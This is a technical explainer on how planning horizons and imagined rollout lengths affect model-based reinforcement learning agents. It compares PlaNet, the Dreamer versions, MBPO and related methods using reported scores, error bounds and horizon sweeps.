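In the original case the loss is lowest at H = 8. Halving the value error lowers the best horizon to 5, and halving the model and search error raises it to 13. The best horizon therefore gets longer as the model improves and shorter as the value function improves. Halving both errors leaves it at 8 because only their ratio matters, so an agent that improves a great deal during training may still need the same horizon.

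The curve is also flat near its lowest point. In the original case, any horizon from 6 to 11 gives a loss within 3% of the best, but a horizon of 20 raises the loss by 46%. The horizon sweep in *HaM-World* showed a similar pattern, with large losses on some tasks at 20 steps.

### Estimating the two errors in a real agent

According to Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020, *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*), nobody can set the horizon H to its optimal value because model and value errors are usually unknown and hard to estimate. Their agent instead averages the estimates from every lookahead length up to H, much as Dreamer does in training. The average favours long rollouts when the weight λ is close to 1 and the value function when λ is close to 0.

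In a test of this, an agent had to swing up a pole on a cart, planning up to 64 steps ahead with a model that set the masses to half their true values. The agent did badly with λ at 0.95 or above, and its performance also began to drop when λ was below 0.6. Starting at λ = 1 and lowering it during training worked better than tuning a fixed H. This fits the toy calculation, since the value function improved during training while the model stayed equally wrong. Even with an exact model and no value function, a planner still did better looking 32 steps ahead than 64, because the longer sequences were harder to optimise.

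Sikchi and colleagues selected short horizons. For agents trained on recorded data, they tried horizons of 2, 4 and 10 steps on 24 combinations of data set and learning algorithm. The best setting used 2 steps in 14 cases, 4 steps in nine and 10 steps in one. They tuned three other settings at the same time, so these results don't isolate the effect of horizon length.

A developer can measure the combined error of the model and the value function by comparing each plan's predicted return with the return the agent then receives. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports this gap for several planners that use a terminal value. The predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 with 10-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30-step plans. Most of the gap was already present at 10 steps, and the paper attributes it to a value function that is optimistic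 because of how it was trained. The 10-step figures cover more models than the 30-step ones, so the increase is only approximate.

Total prediction error is a poor measure of the model error that matters for planning. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Half of the 12 state variables are irrelevant to the task. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% led to success rates of 97% and 37%. Across 55 models, success correlated at −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant variables. Errors on those variables did more damage in deeper plans.

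A developer who judges a model by its total error could therefore choose a horizon that is much too long, or one that is much too short if most of the error is harmless. Wang and colleagues knew which variables mattered because they had designed the task. The method failed when they tried to estimate this from a learned model instead.

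## PlaNet and other planners that count nothing beyond the horizon

PlaNet plans 12 steps ahead and has no terminal value to estimate the rewards after that. A short horizon should hurt this kind of planner most, but PlaNet scored above 800 out of 1,000 on four of the six robot-control tasks its developers tested.

### How PlaNet searches for a plan

PlaNet searches with the cross-entropy method. For each of the 12 steps, the planner keeps a mean and a spread for every number in the action, such as the force on one joint. The means start at 0 and the spreads at 1. In each of the ten rounds, the planner draws its 1,000 candidate sequences from bell curves with these means and spreads, then refits the means and spreads to the best 100 sequences. After the last round, it executes the mean of the first action.

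At the next decision, the search starts again from means of 0 instead of reusing the old plan. Hafner and colleagues did this to keep the planner from getting stuck on a plan that small changes can't improve. In their tests, a version that took the best of 1,000 random sequences did worse on all six tasks.

The planner doesn't discount rewards, so a reward at the twelfth step counts as much as one at the first. A plan that ends with the robot about to fall scores the same as one that ends with it balanced, if the rewards up to that point are equal. Replanning helps because the plan made one step later includes the thirteenth step, but by then it may be too late to prevent the fall.

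### What a perfect model would change

Hafner and colleagues also ran the planner with the same settings on the true simulator instead of the learned model. The table compares both versions with D4PG, a model-free agent that learned from camera images over 100,000 episodes, while PlaNet had 1,000. The second column converts PlaNet's 12 steps into environment steps using each task's action repeat.

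| Task | Lookahead in environment steps | PlaNet | Same planner, true simulator | D4PG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 96 | 821 | 850 | 862 |
| Reach a target with an arm | 48 | 832 | 964 | 967 |
| Run as a cheetah | 48 | 662 | 656 | 524 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 24 | 700 | 825 | 985 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 48 | 930 | 993 | 980 |
| Walk on two legs | 24 | 951 | 994 | 968 |

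On the finger task, PlaNet scored 285 points less than D4PG. Planning with the true simulator instead of the learned model recovered 125 of those points, so something other than the model caused the remaining 160. The short lookahead is an obvious candidate, but the search may also have missed good plans, and holding each action for two steps makes control coarser. Wrong predictions don't explain all of the 125 points either, because the simulator version started every plan from the exact state, while PlaNet had to infer the state from images.

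On the cheetah task, PlaNet did about as well with its learned model as with the simulator, so model error seems to have lowered its score very little. Both versions beat D4PG by more than 130 points, but this doesn't show that the planner's horizon was long enough, because higher scores are possible. In a separate test on the same task, Hafner and colleagues tried other planner settings with the true simulator, and the best scored 837. PlaNet's settings therefore lowered its score far more than model error did.

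On the remaining four tasks, the simulator version beat D4PG or came within 12 points of it. With an accurate model, ignoring rewards after 24 to 96 steps lowered scores on these tasks only slightly. In walking, for example, the robot earns reward at every step, and a posture that earns reward now usually lets it earn more later.

The comparison can separate the model's contribution from that of the other factors, but it can't separate those factors from one another. Doing that would require a horizon sweep with the true simulator on every task, and Hafner and colleagues reported one only for the cheetah.

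### Why a longer plan can be worse with a perfect model

In that sweep, 6-step plans were too short and performed poorly. The best horizon was about 8 steps, or 32 environment steps, and much longer plans did worse. Hafner and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger search space. Model error can't explain it, because the simulator made no errors.

The search space grows quickly with the planning horizon. Suppose half of the possible actions at each step are good enough. A random 6-step sequence then has a 1 in 64 chance of being good throughout, so 1,000 samples would contain about 16 such sequences. The chance falls to 1 in 4,096 for 12 steps and about 1 in 17 million for 24. The cross-entropy method doesn't need to find a perfect sequence in the first round, since partly good ones guide the next, but good longer sequences are still harder to find. The cheetah has six joints to control,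 so an 8-step plan consists of 48 numbers and a 12-step plan of 72.

Longer plans also make it harder to choose the first action, which is the only one the planner executes. As the number of random actions after it grows, a sequence's total reward depends more on them, so a good first action can end up in a low-scoring sequence because the later actions happened to be bad.

The best horizon therefore depends on the search budget. In the same test, performance tended to improve with more sequences, more rounds, and refitting to fewer of the best sequences. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found that the best depth on RockSample rose with the number of simulated trajectories. A developer who lengthens the plan without enlarging the search may see the return fall and wrongly blame the model. Even with a fixed number of candidates, planning 20 steps ahead in *HaM-World* took 3.2 to 4.6 times as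 much computation as planning 6.

Researchers who benchmarked model-based methods in 2019 called this problem the planning horizon dilemma and listed it among three key challenges for the field. It also complicates newer horizon sweeps. *ProWorld* (2026), which introduces a world model for reaching goals given as images, reports these success rates:

| Planning horizon | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
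| Success | 66% | 78% | 74% | 68% | 60% |

The paper attributes the decline after 5 steps to accumulated prediction error. That may be right, but Hafner and colleagues got a curve of the same shape from a perfect simulator. Repeating the sweep with a larger search budget would help to show whether the decline comes from prediction error or from the search. If the decline shrank, the search would be at least partly responsible.

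A planner can also use its search budget for one thorough search or for several smaller ones with new observations in between. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compares the two. On Push-T, where the agent pushes an object into place, a single search over 9,000 action sequences succeeded in 67.4% of episodes, while repeated small searches over 1,920 sequences in total succeeded in 36.1%. With equal total budgets, the single search still did better, succeeding in 70 of 144 episodes against 52. In a maze, the small searches did better, at 89.6% against 77.1%, although they tried far fewer sequences. New observations correct the model's errors, but on some tasks a more thorough search helps more.

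### When short plans rank actions in the wrong order

*Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel, 2019) shows that a short horizon can seriously harm performance. Its Hopper task rewards a one-legged robot for matching a target speed that changes from time to time. The planner has a perfect simulator and no terminal value.

They took the candidate sequences from one round of planning and ran a longer simulation of each to estimate its total return. They then ranked the same sequences by the reward in the first few steps alone, extending the horizon one step at a time. Short horizons put many sequences in the wrong order, and the ranking became approximately correct only near 80 steps. Much of the error comes from momentum. A robot can match the target speed now in a way that makes it fall later, and a short plan includes the reward for the speed but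 not the fall. In their recordings, the robot tracked the target very closely and sometimes fell over.

The ranking comes from a single round of planning, so 80 steps is not a general recommendation. Lu and colleagues' comparison of whole agents provides better evidence. It included POLO, the method from *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, which adds a learned terminal value, and a plain planner that ran three rounds of search. Both simulated the same number of steps. On Hopper with a changing target speed, POLO averaged a reward of 0.57 per step and the plain planner averaged −0.48. Running eight rounds of search instead of three raised the plain planner's average only to −0.30, so weak search was not the main problem.

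On the other tasks (a humanoid, a four-legged robot and several mazes), POLO and the three-round planner differed by at most 0.05, so the lack of a terminal value greatly reduced performance only on Hopper. Two features of the experiment may exaggerate that reduction. The agents never reset after a fall, so a fall did more damage than it would in an ordinary episode, and POLO's value function also encourages exploration.

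Hafner and colleagues had suggested a learned value function as a way to improve PlaNet, and their next agent, Dreamer, has one.

### A 25-step planner with goals 100 steps away

Some planners have no rewards to add up. LeWorldModel's planner predicts the latent state each action sequence would end in and scores the sequence only by the squared distance between that state and the latent state of the goal image. This distance acts as a crude terminal value, since it is the planner's only indication of how much of the task would remain once the plan ends.

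Singh (2026) argues in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* that neither an inaccurate model nor too short a horizon explains LeWorldModel's low success on distant goals. The planner looks 5 model steps ahead, or 25 environment steps. In the two-room task, Singh's most accurate version of LeWorldModel succeeded on 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 20% of goals 100 steps away. Giving it 150 steps instead of 50 raised its success on the 100-step goals only to 26%.

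Singh first tested the model on recorded actions. The model's prediction error was 9% of the no-change baseline's after 25 environment steps, 15% after 50 and 19% after 75, so its predictions were still informative at three times the planner's longest horizon. The recordings were too short to test 100 steps.

Next, Singh checked whether the planner's score reflects how far away the goal is, using pairs of positions in the two rooms:

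| True distance | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

As the true distance to the goal increases, the latent distance rises at first, barely changes between 80 and 120 units and then falls. A planner far from the goal therefore gets almost no guidance from the latent distance and can even improve its score by moving away. This matches the agent's behavior on the distant goals, where it finished farther from the goal than it started in 26 of its 37 failures.

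A simple linear formula can recover the agent's position from the latent state almost perfectly. Singh therefore kept the model, the search and the 25-step lookahead, and changed only the score. Scoring by the distance between decoded positions raised success on the distant goals from 26% to 88%. Using a small network that estimates how many steps separate two states raised it to 98%, the same rate as on goals 25 steps away. Singh trained this network on pairs of recorded frames, using only the number of steps between them.

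The second score predicts straight-line distance less accurately than the first, but it accounts for the wall. For pairs of states the same distance apart, it predicts 24% more steps on average when the wall lies between them. Decoded positions do not reflect the wall, and the original latent distance is slightly lower across it.

These results strongly suggest that the score was the bottleneck. The planner reached a 98% success rate with the same model once the score changed, so the model must have been accurate enough for planning, which the test on recorded actions alone would not have settled. A 25-step lookahead was also enough, provided the planner had a good estimate of the steps remaining after that.

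Singh's explanation also fits the earlier puzzling result that the least accurate version of LeWorldModel did best on distant goals. In that version, latent distance keeps rising with true distance. Four versions ranked in the same order on distant-goal success as on the quality of their latent distance, although they also differed in other ways.

Model error still mattered with the weights that LeWorldModel's developers released. Their model predicts less accurately, and the learned score's error was initially 74% larger on predicted states than on real ones. Even after Singh retrained the score on predicted states as well, the planner reached only 34% of distant goals with it. The planner reached 70% with the simpler score based on decoded positions and 14% with the original.

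Looking further ahead can also help. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), extending the rollout from 5 to 30 steps raised success from 30% to 52% with replanning, and from 23% to 36% when the planner saw only the first observation. The longer rollout took six times as much computation. Replanning from new observations added 16 percentage points with the 30-step rollout, which was long enough to reach the goal, and 7 with the 5-step rollout.

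Researchers disagree about whether the model has to change. *Predictive but Not Plannable* attributes planning failures to both the latent distance and training that covers only short predictions, and adds training objectives to address both. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and measures the shortest path through a graph of recorded latent states. It argues that ordinary training already makes short distances reliable, so a planner can add them up to estimate long ones.

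Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, also kept the model fixed and trained a score on the number of steps between recorded states. Success in the two-room task, averaged over three trained versions of LeWorldModel, rose from 7.0% to 96.7%, again with plans of 25 environment steps. A much larger search with the original score reached only 2.5% on a related test. The benefit was smaller on Push-T, where the planner also has to predict and control physical contact, which a better score can't do. On that task, a score trained on the state of the task raised success from 40.0% to 52.7% for goals 50 steps away and from 16.0% to 22.0% for goals 75 steps away.

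When the training pairs came from anywhere in an episode, the planner reached 97.5% of goals in the two-room task. When they were at most 50 steps apart, it reached 36.7%, although the number of pairs and the planner were the same. In the first case, the planner needed to look only 25 steps ahead because its score had been trained on pairs much farther apart.

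## How far the Dreamer agents imagine when training a policy

Unlike PlaNet, Dreamer learns a value function that estimates the rewards after the end of each imagined rollout. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer at several imagination horizons, with and without the value function, which shows how far a value function can make up for a short rollout. Later versions of Dreamer mostly kept a horizon of 15 steps. The few experiments with much longer rollouts give conflicting evidence on whether they help.

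### How Dreamer trains its policy

Dreamer starts with five episodes of random actions. It then alternates between 100 training updates and one new episode, in which the current policy acts with some added noise. Each update has five steps:

1. Draw 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps each and train the world model on them.
2. Encode every recorded step as a latent state. This gives 2,500 starting points.
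3. From each starting point, let the policy choose an action, predict the next latent state and reward, and repeat for 15 steps.
4. Estimate the return from every imagined state, using the predicted rewards and the value function.
5. Adjust the policy to raise these estimates, and adjust the value function to match them.

The world model stays fixed during the last three steps. The model, the reward predictor and the value function are all neural networks, so the first Dreamer can calculate how a small change in each imagined action would change the estimated return. It uses these gradients to improve the policy.

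When Dreamer acts, it runs only the policy. Each training update contains 37,500 imagined steps (15 steps from each of 2,500 starting points). At 100 updates per 500-action episode, this is 7,500 imagined steps per action. PlaNet imagines 120,000 steps per action, even after training. Each imagined step takes Dreamer more computation because it also computes gradients, but the smaller number of steps helps explain why Dreamer trained faster.

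### Three ways to estimate the return

Hafner and colleagues compare three estimates of the return from an imagined state. The simplest adds up the predicted rewards until the rollout ends:

V_R = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_H.

V_R ignores every reward after the rollout ends, so it evaluates later actions on fewer rewards. In a 15-step rollout, the first action can affect 15 rewards but the last can affect only one, and the policy learns from both. PlaNet executes only the first action of each plan, so it chooses every action using predicted rewards over the full horizon. At the same H, a policy trained on V_R therefore learns from a shorter horizon on average than PlaNet uses.

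Another estimate uses k predicted rewards and then switches to the value function v:

V_N^k = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k v(s_k).

A k-step value estimate uses the model's predictions up to step k and the value function for everything later. A small k makes the estimate sensitive to errors in the value function, while a large k makes it depend more on the model and on the policy's random choices.

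Dreamer uses a weighted average of these estimates for every k up to H:

V_λ = (1 − λ)(V_N^1 + λV_N^2 + … + λ^(H−2) V_N^(H−1)) + λ^(H−1) V_N^H.

V_λ leaves out no part of the future, although it still depends on the value function for rewards after the rollout. With λ = 0.95 and H = 15, the one-step estimate gets 5% of the weight and the 15-step estimate gets 49%. The average switch to the value function comes after (1 − λ^H)/(1 − λ) steps, or 10.7 in this case. If λ stays at 0.95, that average can never exceed 20, however long the rollout:

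| Imagination horizon | 10 | 15 | 25 | 50 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps before the switch | 8.0 | 10.7 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

If λ stays the same, lengthening the rollout from 15 to 50 steps more than triples the number of imagined steps, but the return estimate for the first state reaches only about 1.7 times as far ahead.

### What happened without the value function

Hafner and colleagues trained three agents to control simulated robots from camera images: Dreamer, PlaNet, and a version of Dreamer that has no value function and trains its policy on V_R. Dreamer did well even at short horizons, and its performance depended less on the horizon than the other two agents' did. The paper plots the scores at each horizon but doesn't list them. At a horizon of 20, Dreamer beat both agents on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other four.

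The agents without a value function succeeded only on tasks that Hafner and colleagues call reactive, such as walking, where good actions earn reward almost immediately. They failed on tasks with the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, and the hopper, a one-legged robot. The acrobot has to swing back and forth to build momentum before it can reach the top, so the first swings bring little reward within 20 steps. Lu and colleagues' planner failed in a similar way on a hopper task with a perfect simulator, so this kind of failure can happen without model error.

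The version of Dreamer without a value function is the most informative comparison because it has the same world model and trains its policy the same way. Its objective also counts only rewards within the imagination horizon, so its failures are relevant to designs that limit an agent to short-term goals.

The comparison still isn't perfectly controlled. V_R doesn't discount rewards within the rollout, while V_λ does. Each agent also collects its own training data, so a policy that never gets the hopper upright gives its model no examples of an upright hopper. Some of the drop in performance may come from this poorer data, although removing the value function would still be the original cause.

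### Why Dreamer's lead over PlaNet has several causes

After 5 million environment steps, Dreamer averaged 823 points out of 1,000 across the 20 tasks, and PlaNet averaged 332. The model-free agent D4PG averaged 786 after 20 times as much experience. The difference between Dreamer and PlaNet varied greatly by task:

| Task | PlaNet | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Walk on two legs | 945 | 962 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 495 | 499 |
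| Run on two legs | 626 | 825 |
| Swing up the acrobot | 3 | 365 |
| Stand on one leg (hopper) | 6 | 924 |
| Swing up a pole on a cart, with sparse rewards | 1 | 812 |

PlaNet came closest to Dreamer on tasks with immediate rewards and scored almost nothing on tasks that need long preparation. A short lookahead would produce this pattern, but it can't explain the whole gap of about 490 points, because Dreamer's rollouts were only 15 steps long, 3 more than the plans in PlaNet's original design.

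The action repeat also changed. PlaNet's developers had originally chosen it separately for each task, but for this comparison Hafner and colleagues fixed it at 2. PlaNet's scores on the six tasks from its original paper show how much this may have mattered:

| Task | Original action repeat | Original score | Score with action repeat 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 8 | 821 | 313 |
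| Reach a target with an arm | 4 | 832 | 469 |
| Run as a cheetah | 4 | 662 | 496 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 4 | 930 | 456 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 2 | 700 | 495 |
| Walk on two legs | 2 | 951 | 945 |

On the four tasks where the action repeat fell, PlaNet's average score dropped from 811 to 433, even though it trained on five times as many episodes. Part of this drop may be a horizon effect, because a 12-step plan covers only 24 environment steps at an action repeat of 2, compared with 96 on the pole task in the original runs. But the action repeat also affects how the agent explores and how often it has to choose an action. On the finger task, the score fell by 205 points with no change in action repeat, so the two sets of runs must have differed in some other way or varied by chance. The shared action repeat of 2 was also the setting that worked best for Dreamer across tasks.

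Finally, Dreamer learns a policy and can improve it over many thousands of updates, while PlaNet starts every search from scratch and may miss good plans. The two agents could therefore score differently even with the same horizon and value function.

### The horizon in later versions

The imagination horizon has changed little since 2019, but the discount factor has risen. The last column gives the share of the discounted return that falls within the rollout, assuming a constant reward.

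| Agent | Imagination horizon | γ | Discount horizon | Share within the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, robot control | 15 | 0.99 | 100 | 14% |
| Dreamer, Atari and DeepMind Lab | 10 | 0.99 | 100 | 10% |
| DreamerV2, Atari | 15 | 0.995 or 0.999 | 200 or 1,000 | 7% or 1.5% |
| DreamerV3, all tasks | 15 | 0.997 | 333 | 4% |
| Dreamer 4, Minecraft | not reported | 0.997 | 333 | unknown |

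Hafner and colleagues shortened the first Dreamer's rollouts to 10 steps on Atari games and DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, because these tasks are more complex. DreamerV2 returned to 15 steps on Atari with a revised world model. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* gives DreamerV2's discount factor as 0.999 in the text and 0.995 in the list of settings.

DreamerV3, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, uses the same 15-step imagination horizon and the same discount factor on more than 150 tasks. Hafner and colleagues changed how it trains its value function, which now learns mainly from imagined rollouts but also from recorded ones, with a weight of 0.3. Adding the recorded rollouts helps when rewards are hard to predict. They tested the effects of removing individual techniques and of changing the model's size and the amount of training per environment step. They didn't test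 other imagination horizons, so the agent's success with 15 steps doesn't show that 15 is the best choice.

DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft even though its imagined rollouts last less than a second. All ten trained agents found at least one diamond during training, but by the end they found one in only 0.4% of episodes. Each agent received a reward for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, so it could learn its value function one item at a time. Short rollouts can therefore work on a very long task if there are rewards along the way.

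Hafner and colleagues do not report the length of Dreamer 4's imagined rollouts or test different lengths, so their results don't show which length is best. Training on imagined rollouts did clearly help with the hardest items. Before this training, the agent had learned only to imitate recorded human play, and it made an iron pickaxe in 17% of episodes and found a diamond in 0%. Afterward, those shares were 29% and 0.7%.

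### Experiments with longer rollouts

Orsula (2024), in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, noted that little research had explored the effect of the imagination horizon. Orsula trained DreamerV3 agents with horizons of 10, 25 and 50 steps to control a simulated robot arm that plays air hockey. The arm receives 50 commands per second, so the imagined rollouts last from 0.2 seconds to 1 second. Agents with longer horizons learned more steadily, earned more reward and won matches against those with shorter ones.

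This may be because the agent receives a reward only when someone scores or when it commits a fault, such as leaving the puck on its own side for too long. A one-second rollout is more likely than a shorter one to include both a shot and its result, which leaves less for the value function to estimate. The model also received the positions of the puck and mallets directly, which are probably easier to learn from than images.

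Schäfer and colleagues found the opposite on the walking task, where DreamerV3's reward fell by more than half with 64-step rollouts instead of 15-step ones. If they left λ at 0.95, the average number of steps before the switch to the value function rose only from 10.7 to 19.2. But about three quarters of the imagined steps came after the fifteenth, and the policy never trained on those with the shorter rollouts. The longer rollouts may therefore have changed the states the policy learned from more than they extended its lookahead.

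The two results fit the trade-off between model error and value error. In air hockey, rewards are rare, which makes values hard to learn, so predicting further ahead can help. In walking, rewards come at every step, and the model predicted foot impacts poorly. But neither experiment measured both errors, and each covers only one task.

More recent work often keeps the 15-step setting. In *Tiny Dreamer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a camera-guided drone on 15-step rollouts, which last 0.75 seconds at its real-flight rate of 20 commands per second. Their model's squared error in latent space rose about ninefold, from 0.019 after one step to 0.169 after 20. That model receives the drone's thrust, response lag and command delay as inputs. Without them, the 20-step error was 0.294, so a large part of that error came from missing information about the drone, not from rollout length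 alone.

Li and colleagues also tested an agent with a horizon of zero, which flew through a series of gates in 79% of attempts, compared with 89% for the agent with 15-step rollouts. They warn that this comparison does not isolate the effect of the horizon. Dreamer trains its policy only on imagined steps, so they had to train the zero-horizon agent with a different algorithm.

### What a longer rollout costs

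Computation rises roughly in proportion to the number of imagined steps, and the steps must run in order because each action depends on the state before it. Memory use also rises, and Orsula's 50-step rollouts filled the graphics card's memory. Dreamer 4 saves memory by starting only one rollout from each recorded sequence, whereas earlier versions started one from every step.

Imagining takes more computation with diffusion models, which generate each prediction by removing noise over several passes through the network. Dreamer 4 needs four passes per frame through a model with 1.6 billion parameters. In *Horizon Imagination*, Cohen, Nabati and colleagues (2026) reduced this computation by generating several future frames at once. The policy must then choose later actions while the frames they depend on are still noisy, and its choices may change as the frames become clearer. Drawing a new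 random action after every pass would cause many needless changes, so they reuse the same random numbers throughout, and the action changes only if the policy's probabilities change. On several games, their agent performed as well with half the usual number of passes. They did not test whether longer rollouts improve the policy.

Longer rollouts can also make the policy's training signal less reliable. The first Dreamer calculates gradients through the whole chain of predictions, and each step can multiply them. If every step multiplies the first action's effect by 1.1, that effect is about 4 times as large after 15 steps and 117 times as large after 50. V_λ reduces this problem by giving less weight to the longest estimates.

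DreamerV3 avoids these chains of gradients by making an imagined action more likely if its return was higher than the value function predicted. But the return from a long rollout depends on many later random choices, which makes it harder to tell whether one action was good. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* compared the two approaches in DreamerV2 and found that gradients through the model worked much better for robot control, while the return-based method worked much better on Atari.

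Model error is harder to control because training changes which states the policy visits. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that errors compound along the trajectories the policy chooses, and that a fixed model fails most often in states that only the changed policy visits. A policy can therefore exploit the model's errors as a planner can, and a longer rollout gives it more chances to do so.

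The first three versions of Dreamer can correct such errors by trying the policy in the real environment and retraining the model on the results. Dreamer 4 learns only from recordings, so it can't do this. Instead, it penalises the policy for moving too far from the behaviour it learned by imitation, which should keep its rollouts closer to situations in the data.

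## MBPO and the choice between short and long rollouts

MBPO, like Dreamer, trains a policy on imagined rollouts, but it splits each rollout into single steps and gives them to an ordinary model-free learner as extra experience. In the original experiments, single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. More recent agents have done well with rollouts of 50 to several hundred steps, so the early preference for short rollouts may have been wrong, or may have suited only the models and tasks of the time.

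### How MBPO uses its model

MBPO alternates between collecting real experience and training on predicted experience:

1. Every 1,000 real steps, train an ensemble of seven networks on all the real experience so far. Each network predicts a probability distribution over the next state and reward.
2. After each real step, draw 400 states at random from past experience.
3. From each of these states, run the current policy in the model for k steps, picking a network at random for every prediction, and store the results.
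4. Update the policy and value function 20 to 40 times on the stored predictions.

MBPO trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free method. SAC uses temporal-difference learning, so each update combines the reward from one step with the value function's estimate of all later rewards, whatever the rollout length k.

The rollout length k mainly changes which states the learner trains on. With k = 1, every update starts from a state the agent visited. With a larger k, many updates start from predicted states that the current policy would reach but the agent may never have visited.

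MBPO needed far less real experience than model-free methods. On Ant, a task with a simulated four-legged robot, it performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million.

### What the return bound implies about rollout length

Janner and colleagues derived a bound on how far the policy's true return can fall below its return in branched rollouts. In the theory, a branched rollout follows an older policy in the real environment up to some state, then follows the current policy in the model for k steps. The bound uses two errors:

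- ε_m is the model's average one-step error on states that the older policy visits, measured as a difference between probability distributions.
- ε_π is the largest difference between the action probabilities of the current policy and those of the older one.

With R_max as the largest reward, the gap is at most

2R_max × [γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1−γ)² + (γ^k + 2)ε_π/(1−γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)].

The first two terms shrink as k grows, because a longer rollout relies less on the older policy. The third grows because the rollout relies more on the model. With the common factor 2R_max/(1−γ) left out, one more step reduces the sum of the first two terms by γ^k ε_π and increases the third by ε_m + 2ε_π. The increase is always larger, so the bound is tightest at k = 0, which means not using the model at all.

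The extra 2ε_π comes from a pessimistic assumption about how much worse the model gets when the policy changes. To test this assumption, Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data, kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and measured the model's error as the policy changed. The error rose, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

They therefore derived a second bound that uses ε_m′, the model's error on states that the current policy visits:

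2R_max × [γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1−γ)² + γ^k ε_π/(1−γ) + k ε_m′/(1−γ)].

Now an extra step adds only ε_m′ in model error, so it tightens the bound as long as γ^k ε_π is greater than ε_m′. The best k is above zero whenever the model's error is smaller than the change in the policy. With γ = 0.99, the best k is 11 if ε_m′ is 90% of ε_π, and 69 if ε_m′ is 50% of ε_π.

This bound explains why a model can help, but it is a poor way to choose k. The best k is very sensitive to ε_m′, which a developer has to extrapolate from older data. The bound also leaves out the benefit of having more training data. If the policy has not changed, the best k under the bound is zero, even though the model's predictions could still help the learner avoid overfitting to a small amount of real experience. That benefit seems to be large in practice. When Janner and colleagues gave SAC a similarly high number of updates per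 real step but no model data, it learned only slightly faster than usual.

*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares branched rollouts with rollouts that cover the agent's whole discount horizon. Its bound for full rollouts multiplies model error by 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99. Branched rollouts averaging 10 steps reduce that factor to 1,000. This reduction depends on the current policy staying close to the one that collected the data, because the short rollouts start from states in that data.

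### What happened when researchers varied the length

Janner and colleagues tested several rollout lengths on Hopper, the one-legged robot. The best schedule kept the rollout length, k, at 1 for the first 20,000 real steps and then raised it steadily to 15 by step 100,000, as the model improved. Keeping k at 1 throughout retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and with 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively. The paper plots these results without listing scores, and it makes this comparison only on Hopper. On other tasks, the best settings ranged from a constant k of 1 to a gradual increase to 25.

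The 200-step result is surprising because Janner and colleagues judged the model accurate enough for rollouts of that length. Either small errors damaged training more than expected, or the later parts of the rollouts added little of use.

*Physics-informed Dyna-Style Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Control* (2021) reports a similar pattern with rollouts of 3, 8, 40 and 120 steps. The agent did best with 8 steps at almost every stage of training. Predictions matched the real system well up to 8 steps but were far off by 40. Agents trained on rollouts of 40 steps or more were still hard to improve after further training without the model, so the bad predictions had a lasting effect.

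Researchers often measure rollout error by replaying a fixed sequence of actions in the model, which may exaggerate the error. To show how errors accumulate on Hopper, Janner and colleagues replayed one 450-step sequence 1,000 times, and the regular hopping motion gradually broke down. Unlike a policy, a fixed sequence cannot respond when the simulated robot starts to tip over. *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024) found that letting a policy react to the simulated state makes a drastic difference to the error, and that long rollouts then sometimes gave better value estimates than model-free learning did.

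The open-loop test also replays recorded actions without adjusting them to the predicted states, so it can overstate the error for a policy that corrects small deviations. A developer can check for this by running the current policy in both the model and the real environment from the same starting states.

### Choosing the length from the model's error

Using a single rollout length ignores differences in the model's accuracy from state to state. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead chose a horizon for each state. Their agent, AdaMVE, uses the model for value expansion: it adds up predicted rewards for h steps, then uses its value function to estimate the rewards after that. Here the rollout length does set the planning horizon for each update.

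AdaMVE learns to predict its model's error in the same way that it learns to predict reward. After each real step, it measures the distance between the predicted next state and the real one. It then trains an error function E on the rule

E(state, h) = error at this step + γ × E(next state, h − 1).

The result, E, estimates the model's total error over the next h steps. AdaMVE computes a value estimate for every h from 0 to a maximum, then averages these estimates with weights proportional to exp(−E/τ), where τ is a small constant. Horizons with a large expected error therefore get almost no weight.

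Xiao and colleagues tested this in a four-room maze with a model that was perfect in three rooms and random in the fourth. AdaMVE learned to use a horizon of about zero in the fourth room and longer horizons elsewhere. It learned faster than a model-free agent and beat agents with fixed horizons of 1 and 3 steps. An agent with a fixed 5-step horizon failed to learn.

The method worked less well when the agent had to learn its model during training. On simulated robot and navigation tasks, plain AdaMVE did no better than the agents it was compared with, because the model kept changing and its error was hard to track. It beat them only after Xiao and colleagues trained the model on the half of each batch with the lowest estimated error. A fixed horizon of 1 step did better than one of 3 or 5 steps on all of these tasks.

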